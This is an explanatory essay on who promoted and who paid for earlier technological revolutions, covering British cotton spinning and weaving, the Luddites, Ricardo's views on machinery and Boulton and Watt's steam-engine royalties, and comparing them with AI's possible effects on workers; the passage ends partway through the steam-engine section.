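# How earlier technological revolutions were promoted and who paid for them, compared with AI

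## The comparison and the terms it needs

Since the 1770s, industrial economies have adopted one new kind of machinery after another: spinning machines and power looms, steam engines, threshing machines, railways, electric power, dial telephones, container ports. Inventors, investors, employers and governments promoted them with promises of cheap goods, more work and general prosperity. Many of those promises eventually came true, but the costs often fell on people who gained little. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in these episodes because its makers and investors also promise prosperity and because it may take over a great deal of paid work. *The Economics of Technological Change* (Krugman, 2026) points out that attempts to work out how machines affect workers go back more than two centuries, to the beginnings of economics.

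One side of the present dispute holds that machines have always made people better off in the end. George (2026), in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, makes this case for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. George rejects the "lump of labour" fallacy, the assumption that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes over leaves one fewer for people. George argues that human wants keep growing, and that the work of meeting them grows too. Farming employed roughly a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and about 2% by 2017. Farm output almost tripled, and the workers went to factories, shops, offices and hospitals. George still expects "painful transitions" and supports retraining.

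The other side points to how long early factory workers waited for a share of the gains. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) accepts the optimistic view over centuries but finds a worse record over decades. In the early Industrial Revolution, output per worker rose while real wages (pay adjusted for prices) stagnated. Wages began to follow productivity only after the mid-nineteenth century. Economic historians call this gap Engels' pause and still argue about its size and cause.

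These two positions contradict each other less than their tone suggests. George considers the long-run effect on everyone, while Kishtainy asks about the people who were there at the time. Much also depends on the starting date. Solon, in *AI Revolution Will Bring Prosperity*, supports the optimistic view by noting that British real wages doubled between 1840 and 1900, but 1840 is about when Engels' pause ended, so the figure leaves out the decades in dispute. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues, who wrote that by many estimates wages took "longer than an average working lifetime" to reflect the higher productivity of the Industrial Revolution, so a typical worker who was already an adult when the machines arrived would never have received those higher wages.

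*The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023) gives three reasons to compare AI with the Industrial Revolution rather than with more recent changes such as computers and the internet. The Industrial Revolution may have displaced workers on a scale that no later change has matched. Its inventors meant to replace labour, as many developers of AI do, whereas early digital technology mostly helped people do their existing jobs. And those older episodes are over, so historians can follow them from beginning to end. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) challenges the point about scale. It argues that the mix of British occupations changed little until the 1850s, and then only about as fast as it does today. If that is right, a slump in one trade could be severe without upheaval across the whole labour market, and the old cases are a better guide to AI's effects on particular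 trades than on a nation as a whole.

### General-purpose technologies and narrower machines

Economists call an invention a general-purpose technology if it is used widely across the economy, keeps improving, and makes further inventions possible in the industries that adopt it. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), a United States government reference text, sets out these properties and gives examples including steam engines, the factory system, electricity, semiconductors and the internet. Kishtainy contrasts such technologies with a better bread oven, which makes only bakers more productive. Kishtainy thinks AI probably qualifies, and adds that it may also be a new method of invention, since researchers can use it to come up with ideas.

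The benefits of such technologies tend to come late because users have to reorganise around them. Steam power meant moving workers into factories, electrification meant rebuilding production lines, and computers meant changing how firms ran their offices. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam raised British productivity only after 1830, half a century after James Watt had made the engine efficient enough to drive a factory. The losses can come sooner, since a single mill with a few dozen power looms can undercut nearby hand weavers long before steam measurably raises national productivity.

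Several machines in the comparison have much narrower uses than steam or electricity. A power loom weaves cloth, a threshing machine separates grain from straw, and neither is much use for anything else. Dial telephones and container cranes are nearly as specialised. The comparison includes these machines because the losses they caused are better recorded. When a machine replaces one trade, historians can follow that trade's pay and numbers. A yearly wage series for British handloom weavers, for example, runs from 1806 to 1862. Historians can't identify who lost out to steam in the same way, because its effects spread through mines, mills, ships and railways over a century and mixed with other changes.

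Relying on good records introduces a bias, though. Parliament investigated the handloom weavers because they had petitioned for help, and Acemoglu and Johnson note that petitioners had some reason to exaggerate. Witnesses with no sympathy for the weavers gave much the same account, which makes exaggeration less likely in this case. But trades that absorbed a new machine without trouble had nothing to petition about, so bad cases are probably overrepresented among the well-documented ones. We therefore shouldn't use these cases to estimate how often machines do harm, but they are better evidence of how the harm comes about and what ends it.

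### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each technology, AI included:

1. Who promoted it, to whom, and with what promise?
2. Who bore the costs?
3. Who gained, and when?
4. What changed the division?

Promotion here means any way of selling a technology to buyers, investors, governments, workers or the public, including advertisements, demonstrations, pamphlets and forecasts. The audience matters as much as the message, since promoters may tell a factory owner that a machine saves wages and tell the public that it creates work. George's essay is promotion in this sense because Andreessen Horowitz gains if AI companies prosper. That interest is a reason to check the essay's argument, though it isn't evidence that the argument is wrong.

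The distribution of costs covers more than lost jobs and lower pay. Investors can lose their savings when a company fails, customers can pay higher bills, and workers can lose fingers. A law, a union contract, a new industry that needs workers, or a fall in food prices can change the distribution.

Who gained, and when, is the easiest question to answer badly. George offers American travel agents as a reassuring example, drawing on Ernie Tedeschi, an economist at the payments company Stripe. Travel agencies now employ about half as many people as in 2000, almost certainly because of technology. Average weekly earnings at the agencies rose from 87% of the economy-wide average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. The share of Americans with a job, adjusted for ageing, is about the same as in 2000, so George concludes that the agents who left found work elsewhere.

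The national employment rate cannot show how the former travel agents fared. It would look the same if they had taken worse jobs, or had retired early while younger people filled better ones. The average earnings of travel agents can also mislead, because if the lowest-paid agents left first, the average would rise without anyone getting a raise. Finding out who lost out would require tracing the people who worked as travel agents in 2000. They are incumbent workers, meaning people already employed in a trade when automation reaches it, as distinct from those who would have joined it later. The fortunes of incumbent workers and of the workforce as a whole can move in opposite directions for decades.

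### How output per worker can rise while demand for labour falls

Acemoglu and Johnson, both economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, use the phrase "productivity bandwagon" for the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, held this belief for a time. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labor". Two years later he added a chapter to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* saying that his view of machinery had changed considerably.

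In a workshop, for example, ten workers make 100 units a day by hand, or 10 each. The owner then buys a machine that lets two workers make the same 100 units, which raises daily output per worker from 10 to 50. If the workshop sells no more than before, eight of the ten workers have nothing to do. The owner needs all ten again only if sales rise fivefold, to 500 units a day.

In the same example, suppose the price falls from 10 pence to 5 as the machine cuts costs, while every worker still earns 60 pence a day.

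| | By hand | With machines, same sales | With machines, sales of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold per day | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Workers | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Units per worker | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Revenue | 1,000 pence | 500 pence | 2,500 pence |
| Total wages | 600 pence | 120 pence | 600 pence |
| Wages as a share of revenue | 60% | 24% | 24% |

The jobs come back only if halving the price brings in five times the sales, which is unlikely for most products. Acemoglu and Johnson argue more generally that whether an automating industry rehires depends on how strongly demand responds to price. George concedes in a footnote that demand for some goods runs out, since few households want a third car, but considers it absurd to think that demand for "cognition" is anywhere near its limit. That may well be right, but it doesn't settle how much of the extra thinking people would be paid to do.

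In the last row of the table, all ten workers are back, but their share of the revenue has dropped from 60% to 24%, because the rest of the increased revenue goes to whoever supplies the machines, materials and capital. The equivalent for a whole country is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers.

The general principle depends on the difference between average and marginal productivity. Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers. Marginal productivity is what one more worker would add, and it determines hiring because an employer has no reason to pay a new worker more than that worker brings in. With the machine in place, average output is 50 units, but a third worker would add almost nothing because two can run the machine.

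Economists usually presume that the two measures move together, and in one popular model they have to. The Cobb-Douglas production function makes output Y depend on capital K and labour L as follows, with A standing for the general level of technology and α for a fixed number between 0 and 1:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Marginal productivity is then (1−α) × Y/L, a constant fraction of the average. If α is 0.4, the marginal product is 60% of output per worker, and when output per worker doubles, so does the wage an employer can afford to offer. As Acemoglu and Johnson point out, nothing guarantees that a real economy behaves this way, and automation makes the two measures diverge. A simple way to picture this is a rise in α as machines do more of the work. If output per worker grows by half while 1−α drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the marginal product falls by a quarter, from 0.6 to 0.45 of the original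 output per worker, and the pay employers are willing to offer falls with it.

### When higher productivity does raise wages

Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo use the term "displacement effect" for the fall in demand for labour when machines take over people's tasks. This effect always lowers the labour share, but it doesn't always lower wages, because it can be offset by several things that Acemoglu and Johnson describe.

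One route to new jobs is growth in sales, as in the workshop. Another is hiring in complementary trades, whose work becomes more valuable when a product or task it depends on gets cheaper. When machines made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, weavers, who still worked by hand, were in great demand until power looms could compete with them. Cheaper goods also leave buyers with more money to spend elsewhere, so other industries may hire workers to meet that demand. All these routes work best when the machine saves a lot of money. A machine that costs only slightly less than the workers it replaces still displaces them, but frees up little money to spend on anything else.

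Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new tasks. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. Unlike growth in sales, it raises the labour share as well as wages. Kishtainy lists engineers, machine technicians, software designers and telephone operators among the jobs that steam, electricity and computers brought into being. (The operators' turn to be automated came with the dial telephone.)

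Kishtainy also argues that technology must have both displaced workers and reinstated them. If it had only displaced them, the labour share could not have stayed as steady as the economist Nicholas Kaldor found it to be in the 1960s. If a new job had appeared at once for every job lost, nobody would have had reason to smash machines. Reinstatement has happened, but with a delay. By Acemoglu and Johnson's account, new tasks were not central to British industrialisation until at least the railway age of the 1830s, and did not become widespread until after about 1850. The new tasks also do not necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. Schneider and Vipond report that the central contention of those who fear permanent unemployment from AI is that machines may do the new tasks too.

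A technology that makes workers more valuable may not raise their pay if they have little bargaining power. Where employers and workers bargain over wages, firms keep most of the gain when workers are in a weak position, and some machines weaken workers further by making them easier to monitor. In early industrial Britain, fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Acemoglu and Johnson consider these conditions critical to explaining why workers did not share in the gains.

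Others think the balance of power between employers and workers matters far more than technology. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* blames slow wage growth in the United States on policy decisions that shifted power towards employers, and treats talk of technology as a distraction. This view calls mainly for stronger unions and labour law, while the other calls for steering AI towards new tasks. British history alone cannot settle which is right, because new tasks, votes for working men and legal protection for trade unions all spread in the second half of the nineteenth century, as wages rose.

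## Spinning machines and power looms in Britain, 1760s–1830s

Britain's cotton industry was one of the first to put machinery into factories on a large scale, but it mechanised its two main jobs, spinning raw fibre into yarn and weaving yarn into cloth, at different times. Machines took over cotton spinning from the 1770s, while almost all weavers still used handlooms in 1806. For a generation, weavers prospered from the same machines that ruined the hand spinners, and then mill owners mechanised weaving too.

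### What each machine did

A spinner at a wheel made one thread at a time. She drew combed cotton into a thick, loose cord called a roving, then stretched it with one hand while turning the wheel with the other to twist it into yarn. In 1736 a House of Commons committee heard that it took four spinners to supply one weaver. In 1761 the Society of Arts offered a prize for a machine that would let one person spin six threads at once.

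James Hargreaves, a weaver near Blackburn in Lancashire, probably conceived the spinning jenny in 1764. Daniels explains in *The early English cotton industry* that the machine copied the movements of a spinner's hands. The spinner clamped a row of rovings in a sliding carriage and pulled it back to stretch them, while turning a wheel that spun a row of spindles and twisted all the threads at once. Pushing the carriage forward wound the yarn onto the spindles. Jennies had eight spindles in 1767 and as many as eighty by 1784. They were powered by hand, and a child could work one. Their yarn was too soft for the warp, the lengthwise threads that a loom holds tight, so weavers used it for the weft, the threads that run across.

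Richard Arkwright's water frame, which he patented in 1769, made yarn strong enough for the warp. The roving passed between pairs of rollers, and because each pair turned faster than the one before, they stretched it without any help from a skilled hand. Arkwright first drove the machine with horses and from 1771 with a water wheel at Cromford in Derbyshire. Samuel Crompton's mule, of about 1780, combined the water frame's rollers with the jenny's moving carriage. Acemoglu and Johnson give the working time that cotton spinning required at each stage:

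| Method | Hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton |
|---|---|
| By hand, early 1700s | over 50,000 |
| Crompton's mule, 1780 | 2,000 |
| Mule with 100 spindles, about 1790 | 1,000 |
| Power-assisted mule, about 1795 | 300 |

The first figure works out at 500 hours per pound, or about two months of full-time work, which must describe very fine yarn. Contemporary estimates for English wool run from about one pound a week for fine yarn to seven for coarse, though Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, treat them with suspicion. Spinning productivity still rose enormously by any measure. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that it increased more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830.

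The power loom used water or steam power to do what a weaver did by hand and foot. Early power looms were hardly faster than handlooms, but by the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could weave up to fifteen times as much as a cottage weaver. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 in 1833.

### What inventors and manufacturers told Parliament

Arkwright promoted the water frame partly as a source of work. In his 1769 patent specification, he promised that it would benefit the public by "employing a great number of poor people" and by making better yarn. This kind of argument appealed to Parliament because local ratepayers had to support the poor. In 1774, at the request of Arkwright and his partners, Parliament lifted a ban on printed all-cotton cloth, noting in the Act that the manufacture already employed "many hundreds of poor persons".

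In his *Case* of 1782, Arkwright asked Parliament to extend his patent rights to the end of 1789 as a reward for his services to the country. He said that he and his partners had spent more than £12,000 before making any profit, and that the industry they had founded now employed over 5,000 people and £200,000 of capital. A court had just ruled against his second patent because its description of the machinery was too obscure. Arkwright replied that he had made it obscure on purpose, to stop foreigners copying the machinery. To support his request, he also told Parliament that Hargreaves had died in poverty after rivals stole his invention, but Hargreaves had in fact done moderately well as a mill owner in Nottingham.

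Workers had made their own case two years earlier, when the cotton spinners petitioned the Commons in April 1780. Crowds had already smashed jennies in 1767, and in the autumn of 1779 several thousand people destroyed machinery in Lancashire, including Arkwright's mill at Birkacre. The spinners complained that the patent machines would leave them with no work at all, produced inferior yarn and created a monopoly. They objected much less to small jennies, and told a parliamentary committee that these were "in the Hands of the Poor" while the patent machines were generally "in the Hands of the Rich". A family could keep a jenny of twenty-four spindles at home and earn more with it, which was impossible with a water-powered mill. Rioters in 1779 apparently made the same distinction, sparing jennies of up to twenty spindles and destroying or cutting down the larger ones.

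The Manchester manufacturers answered with their own petition. They argued that if Parliament restricted the machines, foreigners would use them instead. Their witnesses added that the cotton trade had doubled in ten years, that the number of looms had trebled and that weavers' wages had risen. The Commons accepted this evidence and did not restrict the machines.

Daniels, writing in 1920, thought no other decision was reasonable, because most of the distress came from the American war, which had closed export markets. The war did hurt, but it doesn't fully explain the low earnings at the wheel. Both sides agreed that a woman with a single-spindle wheel now earned only about 3 or 4 pence a day, and the spinners said she had earned 10 to 15 pence sixteen years before. The manufacturers said a jenny spinner could earn 24 to 30 pence a day. The spinners gave a lower figure for jennies, 4 to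 6 shillings (48 to 72 pence) a week, but even that was well above what the wheel paid. Wheel and jenny spinners were selling into the same wartime market, so the machine must account for most of the gap in their earnings.

Manufacturers had used the threat of foreign competition to protect the machines from workers, and in 1785 they used it again, this time against Arkwright's patents. They wanted his machinery without paying him for it, and twenty-two firms had already paid a shilling per spindle into a fund to fight the patents. When Arkwright won a case that February, they protested that men who had put everything they had into new mills would be ruined and would leave for other countries, and that thousands of poor people would lose promised jobs. Arkwright lost the next trial in June, and his patent was cancelled in November.

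### The hand spinners

Before the 1770s, women and children all over Britain spun wool, flax and cotton at home. Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people did so around 1770, or 8% of the population, which probably made spinning the biggest source of work outside farming. Nobody counted spinners at the time, so historians estimate their number from how much fibre Britain used and how much one spinner could process. *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) estimates more than 500,000 for 1750 if all had worked full-time, while the historian Craig Muldrew estimates over a million. Even the lowest of these figures is about twice the number of handloom weavers at their peak.

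Most spinners also did other work. They left the wheel at harvest and returned in winter, when farms had little for women to do. Yarn merchants paid them badly, by weight, but the money mattered to poor households. Muldrew thinks spinning often brought in more than a third of a poor family's income, though Humphries and Schneider think he relied on pamphleteers who exaggerated spinners' pay.

That dispute also bears on why people built the machines. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that British spinners had become expensive, which made it worth paying for machines to replace them. Humphries and Schneider found in account books, poor-law records and spinners' own statements that wages were low and rose little before the jenny and water frame appeared. If they are right, inventors and employers had some other motive, such as more consistent yarn or closer control over workers.

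Britain kept no unemployment statistics, so it is harder to measure what happened to the spinners afterwards. Schneider uses more than 200 written sources. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England and found work for women widely available, with spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1832 a royal commission on poor relief sent questions to parishes, and its 1834 report included replies from 1,563 of them. Of these, 34% reported little or irregular work for women, 19% seasonal work (some gave both answers) and 14% none. Schneider also compared the places that appear in both sources. More than 40% had spinning in Young's day, but none reported it in the 1830s, when half had little or irregular work for women.

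These replies can't separate the effect of spinning machines from other changes over those sixty years, including farms hiring fewer women. But several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked about it. The new mills didn't make up for the lost work. In the 1851 census, less than 1% of the population held factory jobs that the new technology had directly created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

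In an older and much more cheerful account, the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond wrote that growing trade soon absorbed the spinners displaced by machines, usually into weaving. Many economists of the time believed the same. This was probably true in Lancashire, where weaving was booming, but it did little for a woman in Suffolk whose husband worked on a farm. According to Humphries and Schneider, mills paid about twice what hand spinning had. But the mills clustered near fast rivers and later in northern towns, and they had few jobs for men, so whole families could not easily follow the work. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, reports that wool spinners' pay in the eastern counties had dropped to 4 pence a day in the 1780s, from 7 or 8 pence forty years before. Thomas Pownall, a former colonial governor, calculated in 1788 that a spinner stepping back and forth at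 her wheel walked thirty-three miles to earn less than three shillings.

A 1780 pamphlet proposed a tax on spinning machines because they replaced workers, perhaps the first proposal of its kind. Parliament did nothing for the spinners. Their families came to depend on men's wages before men earned enough to support a family, and many turned to parish relief. Economic historians later largely forgot about the spinners, partly because women who did several kinds of work left few records of any one occupation.

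### The rise and fall of the handloom weavers

The spinning mills' cheap yarn had to be woven, so demand for weavers rose. Allen's *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* describes it soaring from the 1780s. People could learn plain weaving quickly and do it at home with little money. Farm labourers left the fields to weave, and *The Industrial Revolution* reports that farmers had to raise wages to keep enough workers. According to later accounts of this golden age, from about 1780 to 1800, weavers earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. The number of handloom weavers in cotton rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806.

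Acemoglu and Johnson follow what came next with wage figures that the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910:

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 240 pence | 99 pence |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 121 pence | 124 pence |

Prices did not fall nearly enough to make up for the fall in weavers' pay, and by 1820 their real wages were about a quarter of their golden-age peak. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver could buy if he spent his whole week's earnings on just one of them, then averaged the four weights. The average fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–1825. Pay continued to fall, to 75 pence a week in 1830, though weavers now worked perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

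The power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson blame for the fall in hand weavers' pay, cannot explain much of the early decline. Piece rates were already dropping after 1800, and average pay across the cotton industry fell from 200 pence in 1806 to 150 in 1815. Factory pay was steady, so nearly all of that fall must have been in weavers' pay. Yet in 1813 there were only 2,400 power looms, which were not much faster than hand looms, and more than 200,000 hand weavers. Anyone could enter hand weaving, which had become overcrowded, and war with Napoleon's France kept disrupting its export markets.

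The power loom mattered far more afterwards. In an ordinary slump, weavers could hope that their pay would recover. But by 1833 Britain had 100,000 power looms. If each did the work of seven handlooms, together they could replace 700,000 handloom weavers, nearly three times as many as there were, so a revival in trade would not bring back the old rates of pay.

The number of handloom weavers did not start falling until the 1830s, mainly because most weavers had no other work to go to. In 1820 power-loom weaving employed 11,000 people in all of Britain. Spinning, the obvious related trade, already ran on machines, and Lancashire had no other booming industry. The historian David Landes attributed the delay to men stubbornly refusing to trade their independence for factory discipline, which was surely true of some.

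### The Luddites

Workers usually asked Parliament for help before they broke machines. Yorkshire croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, wanted it to enforce a sixteenth-century law against gig mills, machines that raised the cloth's nap. Parliament instead suspended the old laws on the woollen trade, then repealed them in 1809. Cotton weavers asked for a minimum wage, but the Commons refused in 1808.

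The machine-breaking began in Nottinghamshire. On 11 March 1811, troops in Nottingham broke up a crowd demanding more work and better wages, according to a Smithsonian article quoted in Mind Matters (2019). Bands of men then started breaking stocking frames at night in the name of Ned Ludd, a probably mythical apprentice. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* reproduces part of a reward notice from early 1812 describing masked men with pistols and hammers who entered the house of George Ball, a framework-knitter at Lenton, and destroyed five frames.

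Ball's trade suggests what the attackers wanted. The knitters objected to employers who used wide frames to make shoddy stockings, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship and paid below the customary rate. They had no reason to object to the stocking frame itself, which was more than two hundred years old and provided their living. In Yorkshire, the croppers objected more directly to the machinery, because gig mills and shearing frames did their work. In Lancashire, crowds attacked power-loom mills in the spring of 1812.

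The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the Midlands and the north, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords, arguing that "nothing but absolute want" could have driven the frame-breakers to such violence, but the bill passed both houses easily. Soldiers, spies and hangings had suppressed most of the movement by 1813, though attacks recurred until 1816.

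Transformer argues that the Luddites failed because they were a small, skilled elite, never more than a few thousand active men, while most people stood to gain from cheaper goods. The loudest protest did not come from the largest group of losers, since far more women had lost their spinning work than there were croppers in England. But a large majority in Parliament is weak evidence of what most people thought, because fewer than one man in ten could vote for its members.

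### Ricardo's change of mind

David Ricardo formed his first opinion of machinery during the weavers' good years. In 1817 the economist John Barton wrote to him that machines could reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo disagreed, replying that no new machinery "entirely supersedes the use of the labor of man". He told the Commons much the same in 1819. In 1821, in the new chapter "On Machinery", he wrote that a change which raised the country's net revenue could also "render the population redundant". Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* calls that sentence a recantation in all but name.

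Ricardo's argument depends on the difference between gross revenue, everything a country produces, and net revenue, the part left over as profit and rent. He imagined a capitalist with £20,000. Of this, £7,000 is in buildings and tools, and £13,000 is in food and other necessities, which he uses to pay his workers for a year. The workers produce £15,000 worth of new necessities, the capitalist consumes £2,000 as profit, and £13,000 remains to hire everyone again.

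One year the owner sets half the workers to building a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 but only £7,500 in necessities. After he takes his usual £2,000 profit, £5,500 is left for wages. His capital is still £20,000, so he has lost nothing, but he can now pay for less than half as much labour as before.

Ricardo did not think governments should discourage machines, because capital would then go abroad and even more work would go with it. The Manchester manufacturers had made a similar argument to Parliament in 1780.

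Historians disagree about what changed Ricardo's mind. Several, including Friedrich Hayek and Joseph Schumpeter, have noted how closely the chapter resembles Barton's argument. Acemoglu and Johnson reply that Ricardo had already read and rejected that argument, so events are a more likely cause. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its committee on poor relief while the weavers' protests were at their height. That August, in the Peterloo Massacre, cavalry charged a crowd of perhaps 60,000 at a reform meeting in Manchester, killing up to 18 people. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Nobody has found a statement by Ricardo that the weavers persuaded him, and his example concerns a man who makes food and necessities and doesn't include a power loom.

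Scholars also disagree about how far Ricardo changed his mind. Mokyr and colleagues think he still believed that higher productivity would, in the long run, lead to more saving and so to more demand for labour, and that he had conceded only that workers could suffer in the meantime. Acemoglu and Johnson think he departed further from his earlier view, and quote a letter of June 1821 in which he wrote that if machinery could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labor". Both readings can be right, since the letter describes an extreme case, while his chapter on machinery describes a transition.

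### Factory work and the loss of independence

Ricardo wrote about wages and employment but said little about who gave the orders. The historian E. P. Thompson made that question central to *The Making of the English Working Class*, written in the early 1960s. In a weaver's cottage, children wound bobbins and older ones worked a second loom. The family could talk or sing as they worked and stop to eat when they chose. Thompson wrote that a weaver who entered a mill fell from being "a self-motivated man, however poor" to being a servant or a "hand". He thought weavers resisted working in the power-loom sheds until poverty left them no alternative.

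Acemoglu and Johnson rightly warn against idealising cottage work. A weaver who had to work 16 hours a day to eat had little freedom to choose his hours, and hand spinners had depended on merchants who might bring them no fibre. But in the good years weavers had controlled their own time, and wage figures don't measure the loss of that control, so a family that moved from the loom to the mill could earn more and reasonably feel worse off.

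The mills mostly hired women and children, who cost less than men and were easier to discipline. Early water-powered mills stood in remote valleys where few families wanted to live, so many owners took pauper apprentices, often orphans whom parishes were glad to stop supporting. Children and adults commonly worked twelve hours or more a day. Factory owners in some districts agreed not to hire anyone who had quit a neighbouring mill. The law against combinations applied to employers too, but the government did not enforce it against them. Workers in the mills got little of the new wealth. Their real wages fell by about 10% between 1806 and 1820, and rose little from then until about 1850.

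Living conditions could be as bad as the work. The population of Manchester quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and in parts of the town 7,095 people shared 33 privies. Cholera, typhoid and tuberculosis spread easily in such places.

### Who gained

The owners of successful mills gained most. Cotton grew from about 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7 or 8% by 1811–1813, and its share of exports rose from 6% to 42% between the mid-1780s and the mid-1810s. Robert Peel, who led the campaign against Arkwright's patents and whose son became prime minister, claimed to employ 6,800 people by 1785. No complete record of profits survives, but many employers clearly did very well.

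Inventors' rewards depended more on their business skill than on what they invented. Arkwright may have taken the idea of spinning by rollers from Thomas Highs, a reed-maker who said he had lacked the money to develop it, but the evidence is still inconclusive. Nobody doubts Arkwright's talent for finding partners and building factories, and he became extremely rich, while Crompton, whose mule was the better machine, died poor.

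People who bought cloth, who far outnumbered mill owners, also gained, because cotton clothing became cheaper and more people could afford it. Working families saved only a modest amount, though, since they spent most of their budget on food and only a small part on clothes. For a weaver, cheaper shirts did not come close to making up for the loss of more than half his pay.

Some of the worst harm occurred outside Britain. American planters used slave labour to grow raw cotton for the British mills. The American crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that several standard histories praise the planters for responding quickly to demand without mentioning the enslaved people whom the planters forced to move across the South to grow the cotton.

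The first real changes in the terms of factory work came from Parliament, after the reform of 1832 gave cities such as Manchester their own seats. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day and those under eighteen to twelve. Unlike earlier laws, it provided for inspectors to enforce these rules. The act did not help handloom weavers, because they worked at home.

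## Selling the steam engine, 1775–1830s

Arkwright and the Manchester manufacturers told Parliament that their machines made work for the poor. James Watt, a Scottish instrument maker, and Matthew Boulton, a Birmingham manufacturer, made the narrower promise that their steam engine would burn less coal than the engines already in use. They asked customers to pay them out of the saving.

The older engine, which Thomas Newcomen introduced in 1712, pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and air pressure pushed the piston down into the vacuum. The cold water also chilled the cylinder, and reheating it wasted much of the fresh steam at every stroke. Watt's engine, patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot.

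Engineers compared engines by their "duty", the pounds of water an engine could raise one foot on a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) gives a duty of 7 to 10 million for improved Newcomen engines, 18 million for Watt's first pumping engines and 26 million for his later ones. A Watt engine could therefore do the same pumping with roughly a third to a half of the coal.

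Coal mine owners had little reason to care about saving fuel, because coal was cheap at the pithead. The copper and tin mines of Cornwall had to bring coal from Wales by sea. Boulton and Watt put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801, and by the early 1780s only one Newcomen engine was still working there.

### A royalty on saved coal

The customer's first expense was building the engine. He bought the cylinder, boiler and other parts, built the engine house and paid the men who assembled the engine. Boulton and Watt provided drawings, supervision and a few precise parts such as valves, and took no profit on these. One of their first engines, at Bloomfield Colliery in Staffordshire, cost £2,000 to erect, according to The Hopkin Thomas Project's *Capital and Labour*.

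Once the engine was running, the customer owed Boulton and Watt each year one third of the value of the coal it saved compared with a common engine doing the same work. Pole (1844), in *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine*, adds that they would accept a lump sum worth ten years of payments instead. Boulton assured the Carron ironworks in Scotland that he and Watt would charge nothing unless the engine saved coal.

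Suppose a mine's old engine burns £1,800 of coal a year and a Watt engine does the same pumping with £600 of coal. The second column shows the same mine with coal at a quarter of the price.

| | Dear coal | Cheap coal |
|---|---|---|
| Coal for the old engine | £1,800 | £450 |
| Coal for the Watt engine | £600 | £150 |
| Yearly saving | £1,200 | £300 |
| Owed to Boulton and Watt each year | £400 | £100 |
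| Kept by the mine each year | £800 | £200 |
| Cost of buying out the royalty | £4,000 | £1,000 |

If the new engine costs £2,000, it pays for itself in two and a half years at the mine with expensive coal and in ten years at the mine with cheap coal. The buyout suited an owner who expected to run the engine for well over ten years, but counting on that was risky in a Cornish mine that might run out of ore.

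The royalty helped sell the engine, but Boulton and Watt chose it mainly because they were short of money. They could not afford a large works or a stock of materials, so they had customers buy the parts and took their profit later. Smiles, in *Lives of Boulton and Watt*, describes the partners asking friends for cash on Saturday nights to pay their workmen.

This arrangement was awkward because nobody could weigh the coal that a common engine would have burned. At Poldice mine in 1778, a committee tested the two old engines to settle the figure in advance. Its report, which Pole reproduces, was signed by Boulton, Watt and four other men. It put the old engines' consumption at 14,080 bushels in 61 days, or nearly nine tons a day. The new engine was to draw the same water at six strokes a minute, and the saving would be the difference between the old engines' consumption and what the new engine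 burned at that speed. From 1780 the firm gave Cornish mines printed forms for regular returns of each engine's performance.

Mine owners welcomed these terms at first but came to hate them. They were paying every year for a machine they had already bought, without knowing in advance how much they would owe. Payments were highest in winter, when the engine had the most water to pump and the mine produced least. Both sides could argue over how much coal the engine had burned and how much work it had done. Boulton came to prefer a fixed sum, and the Wheal Virgin mine agreed to £2,500 a year. This disappointed Watt, who was attached to his tables of savings. At Chacewater, where the mine was doing badly, Boulton and Watt had to cut their dues from £2,500 a year to £1,000.

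Pole reports that Boulton and Watt were said to have received nearly £180,000 from Cornwall for coal savings alone. If this was a third of the total savings, the mine owners kept about £360,000, so as a group they did well out of the engine even while they complained about it. An individual mine could still save coal and lose money, because the royalty did not depend on the price of copper. The partners shared some of that risk by taking shares in struggling mines to keep their engines working, and by December 1780 Boulton had an interest in five.

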